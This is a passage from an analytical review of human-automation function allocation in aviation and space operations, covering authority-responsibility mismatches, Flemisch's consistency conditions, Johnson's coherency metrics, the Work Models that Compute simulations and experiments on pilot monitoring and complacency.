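Managers routinely answer for other people's work, and airline captains are legally required to. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) makes the captain responsible for the safety of everyone on board and gives the captain full authority over the other crew members' duties, including those the captain is not certified to perform. Most organisations with more than one level of management have a similar mismatch between who does the work and who answers for it, so the mismatch is not always a design fault.

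Bhattacharyya adds that a designer may create a mismatch on purpose. An agent who answers for work that another agent carries out has a reason to check it, and may catch errors. Checking takes effort and communication. It is efficient to exchange as little information as possible, but safety can require more, so a designer who only minimises the exchange may remove a safeguard.

Two pilots can check each other well because both can fly the aircraft and reach the controls. A check is less useful if the same fault can mislead both agents. If ice has blocked the sensor that feeds the autothrottle, a pilot who reads the speed from that sensor will see nothing wrong. The monitor needs information equivalent to what the other agent has, preferably from a separate source.

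Delegating to a person differs from delegating to a machine mainly because the person takes on some of the responsibility. Woods observed that when people refer a problem to a human specialist, the specialist generally takes over the case, with both authority and responsibility for it. A manager who delegates to a subordinate keeps responsibility for the result, but the subordinate acquires some too. Subordinates who can lose a job or a licence over bad work have a reason to be careful when nobody is watching and to speak up when a task is beyond them. The manager can therefore rely on their training and past work and check only now and then. The autothrottle faces no such consequences, so its supervisor cannot rely on it in the same way.

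These advantages depend on how people work together, so they can disappear even when everyone is human. A manager who must approve hundreds of case files a day from staff who are afraid to admit doubt is in much the same position as the user of Woods's computer consultant. The manager can approve everything or hold everything up, and will be accountable either way. A captain who is accountable for a specialist's duty but doesn't understand it well enough to spot a mistake is not much better off.

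The difference can also shrink when the machine improves. If a machine reliably detected its own limits and handed over control early enough, and its manufacturer accepted responsibility for what it did until then, a supervisor could check it from time to time, as a manager checks a trusted employee. Feigh and Pritchett similarly say that people keep responsibility unless the automation has been proven safe in all foreseeable operating conditions. Few machines that work in a changing environment are likely to meet that condition.

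Responsibility can also move when the work moves. Bhattacharyya gives two examples from current flying: pilots' authority and responsibility both change when the collision avoidance system instructs them to avoid another aircraft, and when they accept a clearance for a visual approach. A designer who moves a function can ask whether responsibility should move with it.

### Flemisch's consistency conditions

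Flemisch and colleagues (2012), who worked mainly on automated vehicles, turned these concerns into conditions a designer can check. They distinguish four concepts. Ability is having the means, including time and tools, to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Authority is what an agent may do, including controlling something and changing who controls it. Control is actually influencing the situation. Responsibility includes the duty an agent has beforehand and the accountability others assess afterwards.

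Their main condition is that an agent's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

They also want control to go to an agent with enough ability and authority, and want agents with more control to carry more of the responsibility. A machine's share of the responsibility falls to the people and organisations behind it. Finally, the person and the machine should have matching information about which of them is in control.

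A car that steers itself on a motorway while the driver supervises can violate each condition in turn. Suppose the lane markings ahead have worn away just before a bend.

| Inconsistency | What happens to the car |
|---|---|
| The machine's authority exceeds its ability | The system may keep steering after its cameras have lost the lane, and the car drifts. |
| The driver's responsibility exceeds their authority | The driver sees the drift, but the car ignores the steering wheel for a few seconds. |
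| The driver's responsibility exceeds their ability | The steering wheel works, but the system hands over one second before the bend, when the driver is not ready. |
| Responsibility does not follow control | The system steers the whole way and causes a crash. The driver answers for all of it and the manufacturer for none. |
| Driver and machine differ on who is in control | The driver believes the system is steering, but it has already switched to manual, so nobody is steering. |

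HAVEit, a European automated driving project that Flemisch and colleagues use as their example, addressed several of these failures. When the system neared its limits, it prompted the driver to take over and kept control until it detected a sign that the driver had done so, such as hands on the wheel or pressure on a pedal. If the driver did not respond, it brought the car to a safe stop. The designers knowingly left one inconsistency. The system could take over in an emergency too sudden for a human to react, but the driver could still override it, because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to.

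The conditions do not rule out every mismatch in Feigh and Pritchett's sense. A second pilot who shares responsibility for the flight path without controlling it can satisfy them, because that pilot is allowed to take over and has the skill and information to do so. The driver who gets only one second's notice does not satisfy them, even with a working steering wheel and the legal right to use it.

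Applying the conditions still takes judgement. Flemisch and colleagues describe responsibility as a share of control, but concede that the share is hardly ever a precise number before something goes wrong. A designer is therefore unlikely to be able to calculate that a driver has 10% more responsibility than authority. It is more practical to ask, for each function the machine carries out, who is accountable for it and whether that person could find out about a failure in time to act.

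## Measuring coherence and mismatch in a model of the work

A designer can list who carries out each function and who is accountable for it, then count the functions where the two differ. The Georgia Tech group did this for an airliner's descent. They also tried to measure coherence, which is harder because it depends on how a person's functions fit together as well as which functions the person has.

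Both numbers come from a work model, which describes all the functions in a job and how they serve its goals without specifying who does them. The modeller can therefore assign the same functions in several ways and compare the results. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* adds simulation to study effects that appear only while the work is being done, but a designer can work out coherence and mismatch on paper.

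Incoherence and mismatches between responsibility and authority are two of the eight issues that *Measuring human-automation function allocation* turns into metrics. The other six are workload, the stability of the work environment, automation that interrupts people, automation's boundary conditions, allocations that limit how people adapt to circumstances, and mission performance. Designers need to look at all eight together because an allocation that does better on one metric may do worse on another.

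### The abstraction hierarchy

The group based its work model on the abstraction hierarchy, a diagram that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed for analysing complex work. The diagram has goals at the top and detailed functions at the bottom, and lines connect each function to the levels above and below. The lines leading up from a function show why somebody performs it, and the lines leading down show how. For example, an agent controls airspeed to manage the aircraft's energy (its height and speed taken together). Managing energy keeps the aircraft manoeuvring as it should, which serves the goal of flying and landing safely.

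Rasmussen's hierarchy usually has five levels, with the physical equipment at the lowest level. Johnson uses four levels, and the lowest contains groups of actions, such as turning a dial, that a computer can simulate.

| Level, from the bottom | Functions in the descent model |
|---|---|
| 4. Goals (2) | Fly and land safely; fly fuel- and time-efficiently |
| 3. Priorities and values (3) | Maintain aircraft manoeuvring; maintain flight rules and regulations; maintain interaction with the air traffic system |
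| 2. General functions (6) | Manage the lateral route, aircraft energy, trajectory, aircraft systems, communication, and the stability of the work environment |
| 1. Detailed functions (10) | Control heading, vertical speed, airspeed, waypoints, vertical profile, communication with controllers, aircraft configuration, aircraft information, operating procedures, and flight deck components |

The coherency level is the highest level of this hierarchy at which one can still fully describe an agent's functions. If the pilot controlled vertical speed and the automation controlled airspeed, neither would fully "manage aircraft energy", so one could describe each agent's functions only at level 1. If the pilot controlled both, that phrase would cover them, and one could describe the pilot's functions at level 2. One can describe a role with a high coherency level briefly and accurately by its purpose.

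The coherency percentage covers the whole team:

coherency percentage = functions that belong wholly to one agent ÷ all functions in the model × 100

The mismatch count is the number of detailed functions that the automation carries out while the pilot remains responsible for the outcome.

### Four ways to fly the same descent

Johnson applies these measures to four allocations. In the highly automated one, which was only a concept at the time, controllers send their instructions by digital data link straight to the flight management system. The system plans the path, and the autopilot and autothrottle follow it. The pilot confirms the messages, runs the checklists and works the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes. The mostly automated allocation differs only in that the pilot receives the instructions and programs them into the system.

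In the mixed allocation, the pilot sets the altitude and speed targets on the mode control panel while the flight management system manages the lateral route. In the mostly manual allocation, the pilot sets every target on the panel, including the heading, but the autopilot and autothrottle still move the controls to meet those targets.

| Allocation | Coherency level | Functions with one owner, out of 21 | Mismatches |
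|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 2 | 14 (67%) | 3 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 15 (71%) | 2 |
| Mixed | 2 | 14 (67%) | 1 |
| Mostly manual | 3 (pilot) | 16 (76%) | 0 |

The mostly manual design was the most coherent, and the highly automated one tied for least coherent. The group had expected these two extremes to be the most coherent, because the designs in between scatter each agent's functions across the work.

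Johnson's explanation is mainly about communication. In the highly automated design, the automation receives the controllers' instructions, but the pilot still has to confirm them and change radio frequencies, so neither performs the whole function. The pilot also has to watch the vertical path closely, so the automation doesn't fully handle "manage aircraft energy" either. Returning communication to the pilot gives that function a single owner and raises the total from 14 to 15, which accounts for the difference between the two most automated designs. Johnson concludes that designers who automate everything a machine can do may overlook what happens to a function when a person still has to do part of it.

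This fits the argument about leftovers, but the group arrived at it after its prediction had failed. Johnson's test for validating the metrics is also weak. The group derived the metrics from known problems with function allocation, then treated them as valid if they detected those problems in the model. No pilots took part in the case study, so it shows that the metrics can distinguish between designs, but not that a pilot would cope better with a design that scores 76% than with one that scores 67%.

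The mixed design also ranks differently on the two measures. It has fewer mismatches than either of the more automated designs, but it ties for the lowest coherence. Reducing the number of functions that a pilot is responsible for but does not perform won't necessarily give the pilot a more coherent set of functions to perform.

Johnson defines the coherency level as the level at which all of an agent's functions can be described, but in practice scores each agent by the highest function assigned to it alone. The pilot in the mostly manual design scores level 3 because two of the three priorities belong entirely to the pilot. That pilot also sets targets for heading, airspeed and vertical speed, which are part of the third priority, which the pilot shares with the automation. The score therefore describes only the best-organised part of the pilot's role, and the scattered tasks may be in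 the rest.

### How much depends on the drawing

Johnson counts each of the ten detailed functions as having a single owner in all four designs, so no design could score below 10 out of 21, or 48%. All the differences in score come from the eleven functions above the detailed ones, and the best and worst designs differ by only two functions.

The counting is also inconsistent. In the highly automated design, Johnson lists actions for both the pilot and the automation under six of the ten detailed functions. Under airspeed, for instance, the automation adjusts the thrust and the pilot monitors the speed. Johnson disregards the pilot's monitoring at this level and gives the whole function to the automation. One level up, however, Johnson counts monitoring, and for that reason does not give the automation the whole of "manage aircraft energy".

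A stricter rule would give an agent a detailed function only if the other agent had no actions in it. Johnson does not apply this rule, but it is easy to apply using the lists of actions. Four detailed functions would have a single owner in the highly automated design, five in the mostly automated one, and six in each of the other two. The highly automated design would then rank last at this level, and the mixed design would tie for first.

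Johnson acknowledges that the absolute scores reflect the modeller's decisions as much as the allocation. In *Modelling the Work of the Flightdeck*, Pritchett models the same work with five general functions instead of six, replacing "manage lateral route" and "manage aircraft energy" with a single "manage aircraft control", which leaves 20 functions in the model. If the pilot and the automation share the new function and everything else keeps its owner, the highly automated design falls to 13 out of 20 (65%) and the mostly manual one rises to 16 out of 20 (80%). The gap grows from about 10 percentage points to 15, although who does what in the cockpit has not changed.

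Johnson argues that designers can still compare scores within one model, provided its links reflect how the work serves its goals. That is reasonable for large differences, but more than one hierarchy can meet this condition, and different hierarchies can rank the designs differently. Johnson groups waypoints with the vertical profile under "manage trajectory", so the mixed design loses a point for giving waypoints to the automation and the vertical profile to the pilot.

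Another modeller could just as sensibly group the functions by direction, putting waypoints with heading and the vertical profile with vertical speed and airspeed. In the mixed design, the automation would have the whole lateral side, so the split would not lower the score. If both agents still shared the vertical side, the mixed and mostly automated designs would tie at 14 out of 20. The choice of grouping matters because managing the vertical side of the descent is a fairly coherent role by Feigh and Pritchett's definition, yet Johnson's grouping ties this arrangement for the lowest score.

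Analysts who draw such hierarchies separately make different choices. *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering* compares hierarchies that its authors drew over similar periods for two similar naval combat vessels, and reports that the models had similar scope and content. *Lessons From a Comparison of Work Domain Models*, on military command and control, also finds some agreement. Some of the differences it reports came from the models' scope and level of detail, and others from more basic choices, such as how to treat sensors and how far to integrate the model. Neither comparison concerns coherency scores. Still, when one function changes the score by nearly five percentage points, a difference of one or two functions between designs is too small to rely on unless it remains when analysts redraw the model.

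### A smaller example

The percentage has another weakness that redrawing would not fix, which a small invented example can show. A greenhouse has one goal, keeping the plants healthy, and two functions under it, watering and heating. Watering consists of checking the soil, deciding how much water to give and opening the valves. Heating consists of checking the air temperature, choosing a target and lighting the heater. That makes nine functions in all, counting the goal and the six tasks. Each task is assigned to either a person or a machine, and both have some of the tasks.

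| The person's tasks (the machine does the rest) | Functions with one owner | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All three watering tasks | Six tasks, watering and heating | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Opening the valves | Six tasks and heating | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Opening the valves and lighting the heater | Six tasks | 6 of 9 (67%) |

The first person has a proper job, because they know how dry the soil is, decide what to do about it and see whether it worked. The second opens a valve when the machine prompts them, presumably because the valve has no motor. This is clearly a leftover task, but the allocation still scores 78%, because the machine does all of the heating and every single task counts as having one owner. The third person has two such tasks and is hardly worse off than the second, yet the score drops by another 11 points.

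The percentage measures how neatly the team has divided the work, without distinguishing people from machines. If the second person and the machine swapped places, so that the person did five of the six tasks and the machine opened the valves, the score would still be 78%. Giving the machine all six tasks would score 100%. A designer could therefore maximise the percentage by removing the person altogether, which would not address Bainbridge's concern about arbitrary collections of tasks.

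It helps to report the coherency level for each agent separately, as Johnson's method allows. The first person reaches level 2 and the other two stay at level 1. A designer could also calculate the share of each person's tasks that belong to functions assigned entirely to that person. This share is 100% for the first person and zero for the other two. Both checks still depend on how the modeller grouped the tasks, but at least they describe the person's role.

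Neither check measures whether the person's functions share information, which is the bottom-up half of Feigh and Pritchett's definition. IJtsma, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) came closer to measuring this in *Computational Assessment of Different Air-Ground Function Allocations*. They described the work of bringing three aircraft in to land at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport as 17 actions, and divided these between air traffic control and the flight crews in ten ways. Their program recorded each time an agent needed a value that another agent had set, and they treated more of these dependencies as a sign of lower coherence. When they deliberately split up related actions, the controller needed about three times as much information as in the next most demanding allocation, although each agent's number of tasks still looked reasonable.

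Regrouping functions higher up a hierarchy cannot change this result, but dividing the actions more or less finely can. A count of information passed between agents can also miss problems with a job. The person who opens the greenhouse valves on command needs only one instruction each time, so the count for that job would be low.

### The zero in the mismatch column

The mostly manual design has no mismatches only because Johnson assumes that the autoflight system is certified for its basic tasks and can therefore count as responsible for them as well as having authority over them. These tasks are controlling heading, airspeed and vertical speed, which the autopilot and autothrottle do in all four designs. If the pilot is accountable for all three, each design gains three mismatches, and the totals become 6, 5, 4 and 3, from the most automated design to the least. Johnson does not give these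 totals.

The assumption is hard to defend, because American law holds the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft. Johnson also writes that the pilot remains responsible for flight safety, and even uses airspeed to explain what a mismatch is. In all four designs, the pilot's actions include monitoring the airspeed during the descent. In the model, this must count as ordinary monitoring, because the model contains no mismatch that would cause it.

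The assumption still has some merit, because certification may give pilots good reason to check a basic function occasionally instead of watching it constantly. All four designs also share the three functions, so leaving them out does not affect the ranking or the differences between designs. It does affect how a reader interprets the bottom row, where a zero suggests that the designer has solved the problem. In the recount, the pilot is still responsible for three functions that a machine performs in the least automated design, and for six in the highly automated one.

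The number of mismatches can also fall without any change in the work. If an airline wrote in its manual that the flight management system was responsible for waypoints, the mostly automated design would have one mismatch instead of two, but a sensible pilot would watch the waypoints as carefully as before.

Every mismatch also has the same weight in the total, so a double bind counts the same as one of the deliberate checks that Bhattacharyya describes. Designers will usually learn more from the list of mismatched functions than from the total.

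For the highly automated design, Johnson's list consists of the vertical profile, the waypoints and communication with controllers. Communication is also one of the functions that made this design less coherent than expected. The mostly automated design returns communication to the pilot, which removes a mismatch and assigns the whole function to one agent. It therefore improves on both measures, even though the pilot has to take each instruction from the controller and enter it by hand.

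## Simulating the work to find hidden monitoring

A designer can tell from a count of mismatched functions where a pilot will have to watch a machine, but not how often, or what else the pilot will be doing at the time. The Georgia Tech group wrote a simulation program, Work Models that Compute, to find out. It takes a work model, assigns each piece of work to an agent and simulates the work over time.

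### How the program runs

The program represents work with resources and actions. A resource is anything in the environment that has a value, such as the aircraft's airspeed or the target speed the pilot has dialled in. An action is a piece of work that one agent does at one moment, reading some resources and changing others. According to Johnson, each action specifies when it should next happen, how long it keeps an agent busy, its priority, which agent carries it out and which agent is responsible for the outcome. A designer can move an action from the pilot to the automation by changing one entry, then run the same flight again.

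The program keeps every action in a list, earliest first. It moves the clock to the time of the first action and passes that action to its agent. The action then changes the resources, calculates when it should next happen and returns to the list in order of that time. As an invented example, suppose the clock is at 100 seconds and the list holds three actions.

| Next time | Action | Busy for | Carries it out | Responsible |
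|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | Switch to the next waypoint | 0.1 s | Flight management system | Pilot |
| 102 s | Extend the flaps | 3 s | Pilot | Pilot |
| 130 s | Enter a newly cleared altitude | 2 s | Pilot | Pilot |

The flight management system switches to the next waypoint, and that action moves to the bottom of the list with a new time of, say, 190 seconds. But the pilot is responsible for the waypoint, so now has to check it. If the check takes four seconds, the pilot is still busy when the flaps are due. A list of the pilot's assigned tasks would include the flaps but not the check, so it would not show that the two overlap.

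The time of an action can depend on the situation. A simulated pilot who is planning ahead decides when to look at the waypoint again with this calculation:

time until the next check = distance to the waypoint ÷ maximum airspeed

With 10 nautical miles to go and a maximum speed of 300 knots, the pilot looks again after two minutes, and with one mile to go, after 12 seconds.

In the group's study of the airliner's descent, the modellers wrote every monitoring action into the model by hand. Bhattacharyya describes a later version that checks, each time an action runs, whether the agent carrying it out is also the agent responsible for it. If not, the program creates a monitoring action for the responsible agent and schedules it immediately afterwards. Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations*, apply the same method to arriving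 aircraft. The method spares designers from listing the monitoring for each allocation, which is the work they are most likely to forget.

The simplest simulated agent performs every action as soon as it receives it, without mistakes or limits. A more elaborate agent can handle only a certain number of actions at a time. When a new action would exceed that limit, the agent delays or interrupts the lowest-priority action and returns to it when it has capacity.

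### A descent flown 360 times

Johnson used the program to simulate the four ways of flying the descent, from highly automated to mostly manual. A simulated Boeing 747-400 started at 31,000 feet and followed a published arrival into Los Angeles down to 150 feet above sea level.

| What varied | Settings |
|---|---|
| Division of work | Highly automated, mostly automated, mixed, mostly manual |
| The pilot's attention | Opportunistic, tactical, strategic |
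| Situation | Flight as planned, late clearance to descend, unexpected re-routing, unexpected tailwind |
| Actions the pilot can handle at once | 3, 7 or 50 (in effect, no limit) |

An opportunistic pilot deals only with immediate needs and monitors only altitude and airspeed. A tactical pilot checks most of the instruments at regular intervals. A strategic pilot times the checks to coming events and takes precautions, such as slowing down when the clearance to descend is late. The planned flight had one version and the three other situations had three each (the tailwind, for instance, blew at 30, 50 or 80 knots), which makes ten versions and 4 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 360 runs.

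| Average per flight | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's actions, with no workload limit | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Interruptions to a briefing or checklist | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds away from the target speed, with no workload limit | 146 | 147 | 161 | 157 |
| Seconds more than 400 feet off the planned path, after a late clearance | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 |

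The pilot had the most to do in the mixed design, which involves both setting targets by hand and checking what the flight management system is doing with the waypoints. So automating one more function can add to the pilot's work.

In the two most automated designs, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring. Monitoring actions tended to take longer than others, so the designs differed less in total action time than in number of actions. The mixed design required 66% more actions than the highly automated one but only 49% more time (2,396 seconds against 1,607). A planned flight lasts about 1,660 seconds, so the pilot in the mixed design often had more than one action under way at once.

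Johnson tested these differences for statistical significance, as an experimenter would with human participants. The total time the pilot spent on actions did not differ significantly between the highly automated and the mostly manual designs. Johnson concluded that automation had changed the nature of the pilot's work without reducing the total amount.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported within the model, since monitoring largely replaced the other kinds of work. The second half is weaker, since the mostly manual design required 42% more actions than the highly automated one, and a difference can fail to reach significance because the results vary a lot.

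The results varied a lot because the group pooled runs with attentive and inattentive pilots on easy and difficult flights. In an experiment with people, a significance test helps to judge whether a difference would hold for pilots who did not take part. The spread in these simulated runs came from settings the modellers chose, and other settings would have produced other significance levels, so the tests don't show how real pilots differ.

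### What the pilot drops first

When the simulated pilot could handle only three actions at once, it dropped monitoring first in all four designs. In the mixed and mostly manual designs, it also had to delay some other work. The opportunistic pilot dropped every monitoring action that came from a mismatch, even with no workload limit.

Both results follow largely from the modellers' assumptions. Johnson gave monitoring a lower priority than other work in most cases, so a busy pilot was bound to drop it first. The opportunistic pilot, by definition, checks only altitude and airspeed. Johnson assigns both checks to functions that do not count as mismatched, on the assumption that the autoflight system is responsible for its basic tasks. If the pilot were accountable for airspeed and vertical speed, as American law suggests, the opportunistic pilot would still do some of the monitoring that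 mismatches cause.

The assumption about priorities is plausible, because a pilot will soon notice forgotten flaps but can usually skip a check without consequence. If it holds, the workload limits reduce monitoring most in the more automated designs, which rely on it most. A busy pilot in such a cockpit may appear to be coping, because the missed monitoring goes unnoticed until the automation goes wrong.

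However, among tactical pilots with the tightest limit, those in the more manual designs dropped more monitoring because they had more hands-on work competing for their attention. More manual work therefore does not guarantee that pilots will monitor the remaining automation.

The simulated pilot also resumes every interrupted task correctly. Johnson cites research in which pilots who were interrupted during a checklist tended to skip a step or abandon the rest, so the model probably understates the harm that overload and interruptions do.

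### Where automation did better

Feigh and Pritchett complain about clumsy automation that interrupts people at bad moments. In these runs, the automation interrupted the pilot's briefings and checklists about five times as often in the two more manual designs as in the two more automated ones. Most of that difference seems to come from the message calling for more drag. The automation held the speed more closely when it managed the whole path, so it needed extra drag less often.

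The more automated designs also coped better with the tailwind, and the aircraft broke fewer of the restrictions on its route. A machine has an obvious advantage in work that consists of small, continual corrections, and the flight management system adjusted its targets constantly. In the more manual designs, even the strategic pilot looked only every 15 seconds, or every two seconds once the aircraft had strayed more than 50 feet. The tactical pilot looked once a minute, and the opportunistic pilot did not correct the vertical path at all.

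When the clearance to descend came late, the more manual designs did better. The pilot could work out the necessary rate of descent and dial it in, while the flight management system kept to a preset maximum. But the modellers had assumed that the pilot would not notice or change this maximum. That was a reasonable way to represent how hard the system is to understand, but it makes the result depend on a guess about what pilots know.

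In the mostly manual design with a tailwind, the strategic pilot checked most often but, contrary to the group's expectations, broke more restrictions than the less attentive pilots. Johnson suggests that the wind brought the aircraft to its next descent early. The simulated controller issued clearances at fixed times, so the aircraft levelled off to wait and was then too close to the next waypoint to descend in time. A real controller could have seen the aircraft on radar and cleared it sooner. The violations may therefore be due more to the controller's fixed timing than to the pilot's share of the work.

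The unusual situations did not increase the pilot's total work, even though Feigh and Pritchett expect automation to cause spikes in workload at such moments. The re-routing required extra programming, but it also shortened the route, so there were fewer waypoints to deal with. Johnson adds that the model did not include every way a pilot might respond. This is a basic limit of the method, because the modellers have to write the pilot's response to a surprise in advance, so they can only simulate surprises they have thought of themselves.

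### Twenty-five ways to divide authority and responsibility

In the descent study, responsibility changed only along with the division of work. Ijtsma and colleagues varied the two separately in their 2015 study of authority-responsibility mismatches. The setting was again three aircraft landing at Schiphol, with three flight crews and one air traffic controller as the agents. They sorted the actions into eight groups, such as speed control, and divided these between air and ground in five ways, from the controller doing everything to the crews doing everything. They divided responsibility in the same five ways and ran all 25 combinations.

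Moving authority to the crews gave them more to do and the controller less. Monitoring appeared wherever one agent had the authority to do a task and another was responsible for it. Ijtsma and colleagues concluded that the total demand on an agent, including both its own actions and its monitoring, depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority.

It is hard to see how that ranking follows from the way they describe the simulation. The demand on an agent is:

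demand = actions it carries out + *w* × actions it is responsible for but others carry out

Here *w* is the amount of work involved in monitoring an action, compared with doing it. For a single action, the possibilities are:

| | Responsible for the outcome | Not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the action | 1 | 1 |
| Does not carry it out | *w* | 0 |

The simulation creates one monitoring action for each action that needs monitoring, so *w* is 1. Authority and responsibility then count equally, so swapping any division of authority with any division of responsibility should leave every agent's total unchanged. Responsibility counts for more only if monitoring an action takes more work than doing it.

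The count does support a narrower point, that a controller who hands speed control to the crews but stays responsible for it has just as much to do, because the controller must check each action they no longer perform. The controller has less to do only after giving up both the work and the responsibility. Bhattacharyya, who used the same 25 combinations, describes the effect on the whole team. The number of actions the operation itself requires stays constant, and only mismatches between who does the work and who is responsible for it add more. The total doubles if one side does all the work and the other is responsible for all of it.

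These figures treat a check as equal to the action it checks, an assumption made for convenience rather than based on measurement. Ijtsma and colleagues call the monitoring actions "empty placeholders", which mark that somebody has to look but do not describe what looking involves. Confirming that the landing gear is down may take only a glance, while judging whether a computer has chosen a good speed can take longer than choosing one. The manager of the office building does not check a lift every time it moves, so *w* can also be close to zero.

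The number of checks also depends on how finely the modellers divide the work. If they described an autothrottle as adjusting the engines fifty times a second, the rule would require the responsible pilot to check it fifty times a second. In Bhattacharyya's version, a separate "physics" agent flies the aircraft, including the automatic movements of the controls and throttle, and the divisions of work between air and ground do not cover this agent. This avoids the absurd number of checks but leaves out the autothrottle monitoring that an accountable crew has to do.

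All the agents in this study acted immediately and never made an error. That assumption is sensible at an early stage, because any trouble must then come from the division of work rather than from a lack of skill. A division that would overload a perfect controller would also overload a real one, but a division that perfect agents can manage may still be too much for people.

The simulation is most informative about timing. In one combination, the controller's work peaked between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and the controller had to monitor heavily at about 100, 180 and 480 seconds. A designer could use such a trace to find when new checks coincide with a burst of other work, which a total for the whole flight would not show.

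### Splitting up related actions

Bhattacharyya ran the 25 combinations twice, once in ordinary conditions and once with an aircraft that needed to land first. Two further runs used a deliberately incoherent allocation, in which the controller calculated the distance to the runway and the crew had to wait for that figure before starting their descent. The controller also worked out how far an aircraft should turn aside to make room for another, but the crew carried out the turn. If the turn did not go as planned, the controller would have to revise it and pass it back to the crew.

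The incoherent allocation considerably increased the information that agents had to pass to one another, although Bhattacharyya gives no figure. It also made one side responsible for every action that the other carried out, so comparing the two runs cannot separate the effect of splitting up related actions from the effect of the extra monitoring. In the earlier study by IJtsma and colleagues, which modelled no monitoring, a similar allocation tripled the controller's need for information, so splitting up the actions must be enough to cause a large increase.

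Breaking up actions that draw on the same information was bound to create more messages. The simulation estimates how many more and shows when agents would need them. Bhattacharyya points out that some of the interleaved steps may have to follow each other quickly, which would make them vulnerable to communication delays. The simulation did not test this because it passed all information instantly.

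It also could not test whether incoherent work leads to worse results. The simulated agents never lost track of anything and performed every action perfectly, so the system performed equally well under all the allocations. The two runs provide evidence that an incoherent allocation requires more communication, but not that it confuses people or causes them to make mistakes, so Bainbridge's concern remains untested.

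### Robots that fail

The group later applied the program to space operations. Ijtsma, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Work Dynamics of Task Work and Teamwork in Function Allocation*, simulated a maintenance mission in orbit by a team of people and various robots. The simulation revealed possible problems with scarce equipment, interdependent actions, and messages that might arrive late. The air traffic studies found the same kinds of problem, but they are harder to avoid in space because a team may have to wait for an answer, while a pilot and a controller can usually talk without delay.

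Ma, Ijtsma and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling and evaluating failures in human-robot teaming using simulation*, dropped the assumption that machines always work. They added robot failures to simulated spacewalks, along with the interruptions that the failures cause and the work of resolving them, and compared how different teams responded. Including failures matters for studying mismatches because, when simulated machines never fail, monitoring them adds work without any benefit, and a designer who looked only at such runs would be tempted to remove it.

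*Computational simulation of adaptation of work strategies in human-robot teams* (IJtsma, 2019) argues that designers should also leave a team more than one workable way of doing the job. The dissertation uses two case studies in space operations to predict how the division of work can widen or narrow that choice. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) argues that more advanced robots need more ability to cooperate with people. It adds that, early in a design, designers still have little help in reasoning about how coordination will unfold.

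### Checking the model against real operators

Johnson's simulated aircraft used a model of the autoflight system that researchers had validated in earlier studies with people, but the model of the pilot had no comparable validation. Johnson recommended comparing the results with data from pilots in a flight simulator or in real operations, and measuring the effort each action takes instead of counting all actions equally.

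Starr, Lightsey and Feigh (2025), in *Work Models that Compute*, compare the program's output with a real satellite operation. Lunar Flashlight was a small NASA satellite that a team of Georgia Tech students operated after its launch in December 2022. Debris in the fuel lines made its thrusters unpredictable, and a single thruster at full power could, within seconds, overload the spinning wheels that kept the satellite pointing the right way. The team therefore rotated the satellite once a minute and fired the thruster at a particular point in each rotation so that the unwanted effects cancelled out.

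Software on the ground tracked the rotation, calculated the timing and prepared the commands. The operators judged how well the thruster was performing, chose the next step from a flowchart and approved each command before it went out. Starr and colleagues modelled this work and compared the simulation with flight data. They also simulated a hypothetical version in which the satellite did everything itself. By this time, the program could generate the work of instructing another agent, confirming that an action was complete, or taking direct control, as well as monitoring.

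Starr and colleagues call their study preliminary, and the flight data are limited because the operators used the software only twice before the thrusters stopped working altogether. The case also suits the program unusually well, because the operators were following a written flowchart for at most 20 minutes and paying attention to a spacecraft they knew was faulty. A close match would be evidence that the program simulates the order and timing of such a procedure correctly, but much weaker evidence about a pilot on a routine descent, who has to keep checking a machine that nearly always works.

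## Experiments with people at the controls

The simulated pilots in the descent study dropped monitoring first because the modellers had ranked it below most other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that real people can also neglect it. Forty participants did some tasks in a flight simulation by hand while an automatic system that sometimes failed handled another. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse than the other group at detecting the system's failures, which the experimenters called complacency.

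When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The common claim that people are poor monitors therefore needs qualifying, at least for sessions of this length. A designer who tested the monitoring job separately would have concluded that people could do it, and found the problem only after adding the rest of their work. This supports Feigh and Pritchett's requirement that an agent be able to perform all its functions together. It does not show whether the problem came from the amount of other work or from how badly that work fitted with the monitoring.

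"Complacency" may also be a harsh word for it. Someone who has several tasks, and a machine that always behaves the same way, has some reason to pay attention to the other tasks instead.

One remedy for poor monitoring is to hand the automated task back to the person now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that switching a task between person and machine improved monitoring, whether the switch was based on a model of the operator or on the operator's actual performance.

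However, doing a task by hand does not always make people more alert to faults in it. In some experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, people who controlled a simple tracking task were quicker than people who only watched to notice a change in how the system responded. But in simulators of large jets, the people who only watched were quicker to notice the aircraft drifting off its heading or pitch. Flying a jet by hand may take up attention that someone who is only watching can give to the instruments.

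### Taking over after a failure

Someone who notices a failure still has to take over the work. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, which then failed. People with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

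Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the system's answers. This fits Bainbridge's account of the operator who has to take over without having followed the process. Bainbridge also worried about the loss of manual skill, which takes much longer than a laboratory session to show.

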